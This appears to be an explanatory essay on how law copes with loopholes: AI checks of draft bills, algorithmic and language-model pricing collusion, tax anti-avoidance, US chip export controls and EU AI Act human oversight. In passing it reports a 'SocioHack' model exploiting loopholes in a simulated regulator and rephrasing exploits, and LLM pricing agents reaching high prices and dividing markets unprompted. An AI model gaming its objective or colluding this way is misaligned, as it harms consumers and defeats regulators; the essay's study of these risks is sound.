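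Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* reports that a drafting error in Estonia let online casinos avoid tax, costing the government about €2 million a month. An AI tool built by a member of the public flagged the error, and the prime minister has encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

The tool's creator is more cautious in *From Slip-Up to Solution*, calling it a rough beta and admitting that some of its "high risk" warnings are very pedantic. The tool also reads only the draft bill, not existing law, so a problem like Australia's would be hard to find with it. That problem arose from how the Australian constitution interacted with other countries' citizenship laws.

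Other checks look for narrower faults. The ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties organisation, has shown how software can map the definitions in an AI bill and find circular ones, where two terms depend on each other. Vermont state legislator Monique Priestley pastes draft provisions into a language model for review, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, points to the tools that programmers use to check software mathematically. Microsoft used one to catch faults in device drivers before they reached customers. Such a tool needs a precise statement of what must never happen, and this is harder to write for a tax law that is meant to be fair than for a printer driver.

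An audit produces more suspected loopholes than a legislature can use unless someone sorts them. The two models wrote 72 tax schemes for Blair-Stanek and colleagues, and the expert judged 18 of them workable, so a reviewer would have to read four schemes, on average, to find one that works. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Models could sort the schemes more cheaply, but their grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

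Publishing the results could also help people exploit the loopholes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 schemes but shared all 36 with researchers at the tax authority. A legislature could similarly keep an audit private until it had fixed the draft.

*Can we rely on law?*, a response to SocioHack, lists this ability to prepare in private as one of lawmakers' advantages. They can also pay for better models than most of the people they regulate, and can take their time before a law comes into force. Afterwards, the advantage tends to shift to those being regulated, because everyone can study the published text while companies keep their plans private. In the essay's hypothetical example, lawmakers draft a bill with the best model of 2027, and three months later newer models find many loopholes in it. Lawmakers could repeat the audit with each new model, but they would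 need another vote to close any loopholes it found.

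## Pricing algorithms and the law against cartels

SocioHack's loopholes only had to get past a simulated regulator, but pricing software already sets rents, hotel rates and petrol prices for real customers. This software can raise prices through an old gap in competition law. Cartel law mostly forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, and learning algorithms can reach high prices without an agreement.

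The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. It bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all of these as requiring some form of agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a 2026 appeals-court ruling available on FindLaw, describes what a plaintiff must show in several ways, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two petrol station owners who settle on a price by phone break this law, but they usually don't if they just watch each other's signs and end up at the same price. A plaintiff with no direct proof of an agreement has to show more than parallel prices, for example that the sellers acted against their own interests.

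### How two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without ever agreeing to, because each expects the others to react to a price cut. Suppose fuel stations A and B face each other on a remote road, and each can charge a high or a low price. The invented figures below show A's weekly profit, and B is in the same position.

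| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | £1,000 | £200 |
| A charges low | £1,500 | £600 |

If the stations competed for only one week, A would earn more by charging the low price whatever B did. The same would be true of B, so both would charge the low price and each would earn £600.

Now suppose they compete every week, and B responds to any price cut by charging the low price for the next two weeks before returning to the high one. If A cuts its price, it gains £500 in the first week but then earns £400 less than usual in each of the next two. It ends up £300 worse off, so it keeps its price high. Drivers pay the high price indefinitely, even though neither owner has promised the other anything.

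The threat of retaliation works better the sooner B notices. A gains £500 for each week before B reacts and loses £400 for each week of retaliation, so to leave A worse off, the retaliation must last more than 1.25 times as long as B took to react. If B checks prices every four weeks, it must retaliate for more than five weeks, but if its software checks every hour, just over an hour and a quarter is enough.

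Software can also make collusion harder. The appeals court cites a 2019 paper by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts of demand make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay a lot.

### What learning algorithms do in simulated markets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could learn this behaviour without help. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates how much each possible price will earn, given the sellers' recent prices. It starts by trying prices at random, corrects its estimates as profits come in, and increasingly chooses the prices with the highest estimates.

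The algorithms could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also seemed to have learned to punish price cuts with a limited period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to high ones. The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied the sellers' costs, demand and the number of sellers.

The high prices are better established than this explanation of them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern with two sellers and then stopped the trained algorithms from learning any further. They found that the apparent punishment deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the algorithms never tried them. In the petrol example, A would keep its price high even though B's retaliation was too mild to make a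 cut unprofitable.

This matters for enforcement, because an investigator who looked for threats would miss what was keeping the price up. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even simpler methods can produce high prices without any punishment. A seller using these methods estimates demand from past sales, then sets the best price according to that estimate. The estimate can be wrong if, for example, it ignores rivals. When two stations happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and may conclude that drivers don't much mind paying more.

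Researchers disagree about how far these simulations apply to real markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to train in a live market, so a seller would have to train it beforehand. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says that competitors may be able to exploit such algorithms. Prices also depend on the algorithm's design. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which Q-learning settled on competitive prices when it had data on what every price would have earned, and on higher prices when it had only the results of its own choices.

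Most of the studies also involve just two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out. Both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. If there were ten stations on the road, one that cut its price could take customers from nine rivals.

The objection that pricing algorithms learn to collude too slowly is weakening. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms, some of which learned to collude much faster than Q-learning. But they did so in only some runs, and the paper used the same kind of simplified market.

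### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices in a market without long training there. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents built on language models compete in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models avoiding actions that might start a price war. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

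Changing seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A regulator who read the instructions might therefore find nothing to object to. Similarly, SocioHack's model exploited loopholes when its instructions asked only for a high score.

Besides raising prices, sellers can avoid competing by dividing a market between them, as agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). American courts treat an agreement to divide a market as automatically illegal, just like an agreement to fix prices, but these agents were not told to cooperate and could not communicate directly.

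### What happened at German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer because sellers seldom reveal what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

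A station might buy software because its local market was already changing, which would make the software look responsible for a change it hadn't caused. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which were less likely to reflect conditions at one station. Assad's 2020 working-paper version gives these estimates:

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
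|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| More than one station | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The pattern suggests that competition weakened once both rivals had the software. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations with no local competitor should have gained too. The pattern doesn't show how competition weakened, though the algorithms may have learned to avoid undercutting, or a supplier may have designed them to avoid it. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved.

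The 28% increase is in the margin, which is the difference between price and cost, so the price drivers pay rises by a smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre, the increase adds a little over 2 cents. Few drivers would notice that, and fewer would sue. Economists could detect it because German fuel prices are public, much as researchers could measure Volkswagen's exhaust on the road.

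### RealPage and the pooling of private data

The best-known American case involves RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of its programs used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It also alleges that the programs had "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

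People designed this arrangement, so it is closer to the Volkswagen case than to Calvano's experiment. Lawyers call the alleged offence a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. Plaintiffs must also show a "rim", an agreement among the landlords themselves.

Renters sued before the federal government did. *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026) identifies the renters' complaint as the first to allege "collusion by algorithm".

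| Stage | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|
| First renters' lawsuit (October 2022) | – |
| Justice Department lawsuit (August 2024) | 22 months |
| Proposed federal settlement (November 2025) | 15 months |
| Court approval (May 2026) | 6 months |

Under the settlement, RealPage may not generally use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models RealPage names in the settlement may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. Limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend that period by up to 18 months.

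RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. But in October 2026 a judge approved settlements in which 41 landlords will pay renters $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report. The landlords deny breaking the law. The renters' case against RealPage continues, and so does a lawsuit by several states, which a judge refused to dismiss (Oregon Business Report, *Rent-pricing case moves forward*, 2026).

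The settlement addresses the pooling of current private data, but RealPage can still use public listings to recommend rents. A critic quoted in Common Dreams called the settlement a sham, arguing that price-fixing with public data is still price-fixing. That is true if landlords have agreed to follow the recommendations. Without an agreement, landlords who check rivals' advertised rents before setting their own are doing what careful sellers normally do.

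### When shared software counts as an agreement

According to Kully and Kadoura, most American courts tend to let a pricing-algorithm case proceed if competitors allegedly gave private information to a supplier that combined it to recommend prices, and to dismiss it otherwise.

Two cases about hotel software from the company Cendyn show how much can depend on this. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2* explains that the judges did not think it was enough that competing hotels independently bought the same software and then charged more. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar case against casino hotels in Atlantic City.

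The Atlantic City guests allege that the hotels sent Cendyn private data on prices and occupancy and accepted its recommended rates 90% of the time. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell 8% while room revenue rose about 22%. Casino hotels have a particular reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices. But they were deciding only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that the guests' allegations were true.

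The two rulings arguably conflict, according to Goerlich, Powell and colleagues in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal (Mondaq, *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos*, 2026).

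The Third Circuit's more useful contribution to oversight may be its view that the guests couldn't explain secret software before they had a chance to demand documents about it. The lower court had faulted them for not explaining how the software combined the hotels' data. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, companies will find it harder to avoid investigation by keeping their algorithms secret.

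The evidence in the case still came largely from people. A Cendyn executive had allegedly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the court took this as a sign of a common plan. Fish and colleagues' language models avoided price wars without such advice from an executive.

### California's and New York's laws

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, private or not, to influence prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or if one person coerces another into following its recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) says that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely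 on competitors' private data.

Cartel cases usually require an agreement, but the coercion rule goes further. The law also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. Higher fines don't affect independent sellers whose software has broken no rule.

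New York went further, but only for housing. It banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". The law took effect in December 2025, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing it against landlords. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), the judge read the law as covering even a consultant who analyses public rents and suggests a price. She treated such recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and thought the law probably restricted more speech than necessary.

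She called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), and the attorney general has asked her to reconsider. A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. In July 2026, New Jersey passed a narrower law that focuses on competitors' private information and parallel pricing, and it takes effect a year later. This law may survive a similar challenge more easily, but it leaves landlords more freedom to use software that relies on public data.

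### What the new rules leave open

| How prices rise | Position in the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supplier pools rivals' private data | Several courts have let such cases proceed, and RealPage has agreed to limits |
| Rivals use the same software with public data | Illegal if they conspire, or in California if one coerces another; a judge has blocked New York's broader rule for landlords |
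| Each seller's own software learns from public prices | Usually lawful without other evidence of an agreement |

Language models could make the last two rows hard to tell apart. If competing shops ask the same model to set their prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm under California law. A plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, and the shops may not know that they use the same model.

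Economists noticed this problem early. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015, before the software spread through German petrol stations. That is better than in the Volkswagen case, where outsiders found the problem about five years after sales began. Legislation was slower. The first state laws came ten years after the idea, and they deal mainly with shared software, leaving algorithms that learn independently largely uncovered.

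Part of the delay is justified. Judges can order sellers to stop exchanging secrets, but they cannot easily order a petrol station to ignore the prices at the station across the road. Banning high prices in general would amount to price control. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) also argues against banning all exchange of information between learning algorithms, and says regulators first need a way to tell harmful collusion from legitimate learning.

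Regulators could test an algorithm's effects instead of looking for an agreement. They would then need to know the competitive price, which depends on the seller's costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which an audit missed inflated prices because they looked like competitive prices for a seller with higher costs. A company could exaggerate its costs to pass such an audit.

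Merger control avoids some of these difficulties, because regulators can stop competitors from merging without proving an agreement or understanding anyone's software. Keeping more sellers in a market also generally makes tacit collusion harder. But merger control would do little where the market has room for only two sellers, such as two petrol stations on the same road.

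## How tax law and chip export controls respond to loopholes

Tax law has two tools against loopholes that cartel law mostly lacks. Courts can judge a transaction by its substance rather than its legal form, and advisers have to report new schemes to the government. American controls on AI chips are much newer, and officials have revised them several times in four years.

The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls the deliberate use of loopholes "creative compliance". *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) gives a British example. Employers avoided national insurance, a tax on pay, by giving staff part of their salary in shares. When legislators extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which wasn't traded on one but which staff could still sell quickly for cash.

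### The Ramsay case

British judges responded to such schemes in *Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, decided in 1981. A company had made a real, taxable gain and bought a scheme that would give it a matching loss on paper. The actual transactions were more complicated, but with invented round figures they worked roughly like this:

1. The company paid £170,000 for shares in a second company, which it controlled, and lent that company two sums of £200,000 at 11% interest.
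2. It used an option in the loan terms to move all the interest onto one loan, which then paid 22% while the other paid nothing.
3. The 22% loan was now worth £370,000. The company sold it and claimed that the £170,000 profit was tax-free, because the law exempted profits on ordinary loans.
4. The expensive loan was a burden of the same size on the borrower, so the shares became worthless. The company claimed a £170,000 loss to set against its real gain.

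Apart from fees, the company ended up no richer or poorer. The judges remarked that the scheme was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Each step was a genuine transaction, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the steps together and found no real loss. Lawyers call this approach substance over form.

Advisers then studied the judgment for clues. According to McBarnet, later schemes left gaps between the steps, took longer than a morning, and included a business purpose, which the company carefully recorded in its minutes. SocioHack's model similarly kept an exploit's mechanism and changed the wording. The tax authority required inspectors to get permission from headquarters before relying on *Ramsay*, because losing a weak case might have narrowed the doctrine.

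Many countries also have a statutory general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage gained through a contrived arrangement, even if the arrangement satisfies every detailed provision. Australia has had one for decades. Britain adopted a narrower version in 2013, which applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

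Regulators may not use a broad power even when they have one. McBarnet describes a British panel that could make companies correct accounts that did not give a "true and fair view", even if the accounts followed the specific rules. In its first decade, the panel never used that power against creative compliance. It had reason to be cautious, since a defeat in court could have encouraged more avoidance, and some of its members thought the power too blunt.

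### What disclosure duties achieved

Tax authorities can't apply an anti-avoidance rule to a scheme they don't know about. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters to report certain kinds of tax scheme to the tax authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC can then challenge a scheme, or ask ministers to change the law, without waiting to find it in thousands of tax returns.

Promoters reported fewer schemes in the year to September 2013 than in any year since the duty to report them began, according to International Tax Review's *Number of UK tax planning schemes drops to record low*. They may have been selling fewer schemes or hiding more. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure* (2012), drawing on a report by the government's auditors, had said that the number of schemes in use was still rising.

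Tax Policy Associates, a group that investigates avoidance schemes, has found some evidence that promoters hide them. It says that every scheme it has examined should have been disclosed and that none had any technical merit. A disclosure duty has little effect on a promoter willing to ignore it unless the penalty is quick and likely. The UK's duty began in 2004, but until 18 March 2026 HMRC, the tax authority, needed a tribunal's approval to impose a penalty. It can now do so directly, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports.

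The broadest measure of success is the tax gap, the share of tax due that HMRC fails to collect. *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (TaxWatch, 2026) reports that it fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 6.4% in 2024–25, but is sceptical of the improvement. These figures combine avoidance with fraud and honest mistakes, so they cannot show how much disclosure contributed to the fall. The gap for corporation tax has risen to 18.1% (HMRC, 2026). Even so, Britain collects well over 90% of the tax it is owed. It has contained avoidance in the sense used here, although about £55 billion a year still goes unpaid for all reasons combined.

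### Rules and standards

Legislators could rely less on detailed rules, which fix in advance what is forbidden, and more on broad standards, which leave that judgment until after someone has acted. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to write than standards, but standards cost more to use, because people have to work out what a court would think and the court then has to decide. Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £100 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £1,000 each time. The rule costs less overall if it is applied more than 1,000 times.

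| Times applied | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1.01 million | £0.2 million |
| 1,000 | £1.1 million | £1.1 million |
| 10,000 | £2 million | £10.1 million |

The figures are invented, but they show why a legislature might use a rule for conduct that occurs every day and a standard for unusual cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

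McBarnet and her co-author Christopher Whelan doubt that rules are more predictable in practice. British companies once had to include a subsidiary's debts in their accounts if they owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. So a company would take half the shares, appoint half the directors and give its own directors two votes each. It then controlled the business without meeting either test, and could leave the debts out. The company's lawyers could predict how the rule would apply, but the investors it was meant to protect could not predict what the accounts would omit.

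In 1989 Parliament broadened the definition of a subsidiary to include any business that a company had a stake in and actually controlled. Companies responded by forming 50-50 joint ventures, in which each partner argued that the other kept it from having control. Standards also tend to turn back into rules, because people ask officials how a standard will apply and then treat the answers as fixed limits. One British accounting standard, which told companies to report the substance of their transactions, took nine years to complete. During that time, detailed examples were added in response to demands for guidance, and some companies treated them as new rules.

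The choice between detailed rules and general principles is less stark than Kaplow's comparison suggests. *Constructing Compliance* supports combining the two throughout the tax code, not just adding one anti-avoidance principle at the end. That seems sensible, although a principle deters only people who expect somebody to apply it.

### Four years of limits on AI chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

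The control applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a chipmaker could avoid it by lowering one number. Within about a month, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800. It calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test. It kept the performance limit and added one for performance density, which is processing performance relative to chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density. It also had fast memory, which the new limits did not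 cover and which is useful for running a finished AI model.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US sets the two limits | – |
| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | 1 month |
| October 2023 | US revises the limits | 11 months |
| Early 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20 | a few months |
| April 2025 | US stops H20 sales | more than a year |
| July 2025 | US agrees to allow them again | 3 months |
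| January 2026 | US agrees to consider licences for the H200 | 6 months |
| November 2026 | US restricts rented computing power | 10 months |

Nvidia sold the redesigned chips openly and customers knew their specifications, so nobody had to discover the redesigns the way the West Virginia researchers had to discover Volkswagen's software. Even so, the bureau took much longer to revise its rules than Nvidia took to respond to them.

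At least one later step loosened the controls. The H200 is roughly twice as powerful as the H20, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*, and until 2026 the government presumed that it would refuse licences to sell it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000. It also limited memory speed, capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, and required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months to relax the controls, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

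Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The US government still bans exports of its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The chip never entered China, and the bureau's published guidance had treated renting computing power as a service outside export control. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

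A commenter on the 2022 export controls warned that Chinese users could get around them by moving their work to computers in other countries. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was "also concerned" and was considering a response. That response took effect on 19 November 2026, about 37 months later.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. The rule combines the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit just by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings. The exporter must also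 get details of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

That presumption is a good answer to companies that know more about their own business than the regulator does, because it discourages secrecy. But the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, and it exempts systems used exclusively to recommend products or content. McBarnet's work suggests that lawyers will look closely at any exemption.

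Regulators can also withdraw a fix. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through an unlisted affiliate.

### Would AI help the regulators or the regulated?

The essay *Can we rely on law?* is optimistic that legal systems can match AI that finds loopholes, provided governments prepare. It argues that regulators have an advantage because they make the rules. They could send AI disputes to specialist adjudicators able to handle many cases. They could ban an activity unless it is licensed, which gives companies less room to get around the law. They could also use the strongest models to help draft laws, and perhaps reserve some of those models for the government.

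Regulated companies have advantages too. They can adopt new tools without waiting for official approval, and they know what they are doing internally. Many laws have gone largely unsearched for loopholes because hiring lawyers to avoid them would cost more than it saved. Companies may also need only one loophole that works. According to the essay, if the regulated product is itself an AI system that can produce legal arguments, exploiting one loophole could help its developer find others.

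The export controls are a fairly demanding test of this optimism, because the bureau already has much of what the essay recommends. It runs a licensing system and can issue a rule before collecting comments. When a commenter asked for longer notice, the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Yet the bureau took more than three years to close a gap that a member of the public had described to it.

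A better AI model for drafting rules would probably not have shortened that delay by much. The bureau had backed a bill that would expressly let it control remote access, but Congress had not passed it when the rule appeared. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. AI can suggest wording in minutes, but officials still have to agree on what they want, and they may hesitate because of trade talks or a company's lobbying. Regulated companies can each try their own idea without agreeing with one another.

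Licensing still requires defining what needs a licence. The chip controls covered exports, and companies avoided them by using the chips outside China. The essay itself notes that buyers in the 1990s got round export limits on powerful computers by networking machines that were each below the threshold.

Access to better models may give the government an advantage over ordinary tax advisers. That advantage is much less secure against AI developers, because they build the strongest models and can use them before the government does. A legislature that relied on a developer's model to draft rules for that developer would also need another way to check the model's advice.

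One use of a loophole can be enough to defeat a rule's purpose if the law cannot undo the result. In *Ramsay*, the court could disallow the claimed loss and collect the tax years later. Even when a tax scheme succeeds, the state usually loses only money, and it can afford to lose some. Nobody can take back computing power once a company has used it to train a model. Export controls therefore depend more on getting the rule right beforehand, when regulators know least about how people will avoid it.

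The essay also suggests that AI could imitate judges well enough to predict how they would apply a broad standard. Honest companies could then check in advance whether a plan was lawful, but people who want to avoid the law could also test their plans in private. The more accurate the predictions, the more the standard would work like a published test. Real judges would have to remain free to disagree with the software, which would bring back some of the uncertainty it was meant to remove.

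In Kaplow's comparison, standards suit unusual conduct because courts have to consider each case separately. But if AI lets many people devise their own plausible workarounds, unusual cases would become common, and standards would become expensive to use just when legislatures needed them most. Specialist adjudicators with AI assistance might keep the cost down. According to the essay, governments could protect a few high-stakes areas of law this way, but not the whole legal system.

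Designing AI agents to follow the law would not stop them from using loopholes on its own, because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out, using a loophole is legal by definition. McBarnet thought that taxpayers would keep avoiding tax until they and their advisers respected the policy behind the law. Developers may be able to train that respect into an agent more directly than a tax office can teach it to accountants, if they can find a reliable way to check that the training worked.

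### What vague standards cost

Vague rules deter some avoidance because nobody knows exactly where the limit is. They also deter honest people from lawful activity, since honest people often have less to gain by testing the limit. One commenter told the bureau that companies unfamiliar with its 2022 controls might "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. Another complained that the rule listed the parties it covered only as examples, so others couldn't tell whether it covered them. The bureau replied that companies that were unsure could ask for an advisory opinion. That helps a company that has a good lawyer and a customer willing to wait, but a long series of such opinions would gradually turn the standard back into rules.

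Precise rules can also hurt honest companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that under the 2026 controls, advanced-chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories, regardless of their conduct. A standard would let an official consider a designer's record, but it would also give that official more power.

The rule-of-law objection is that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act. The British judge Lord Hoffmann argued in 2005 that Parliament can express an intention to tax only through a statute, and that judges should be trusted to interpret it. Any other approach, he wrote in a passage quoted by Tax Adviser, would lead into "dangerous and unpredictable territory". His view allows judges to consider a statute's purpose, but it is harder to reconcile with letting officials decide afterwards that a transaction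 broke the spirit of a law.

The bureau's treatment of rented chips comes close to this. Its 2026 rule said that a restriction dating from 2023 already applied where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advised companies that had broken the restriction to report themselves. But the bureau's earlier guidance had described renting out computing power as outside its rules. The new reading may catch companies that built data centres to get round the controls, but it also exposes those that relied on the earlier guidance. If companies learn that official guidance offers no protection, they have less reason to ask for it and reveal their plans in doing so. The regulator would then lose one of its few ways of hearing about a loophole early.

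## Human review required by law: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A legislature that cannot foresee every loophole can require a person to watch what an AI system does and stop it when something looks wrong. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this in Article 14 for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe.

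### What reviewers must be able to do

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
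- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The article requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A provider could satisfy the wording on automation bias by warning reviewers about it in the manual, even if the warning changed nobody's behaviour. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

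Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule if it considers the second check disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could get someone arrested or deported.

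### When it applies and what it leaves out

Article 14 has not taken effect yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in July of that year the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
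| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date |

The rule in the last row gives companies a reason to sell early. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 can avoid Article 14 as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

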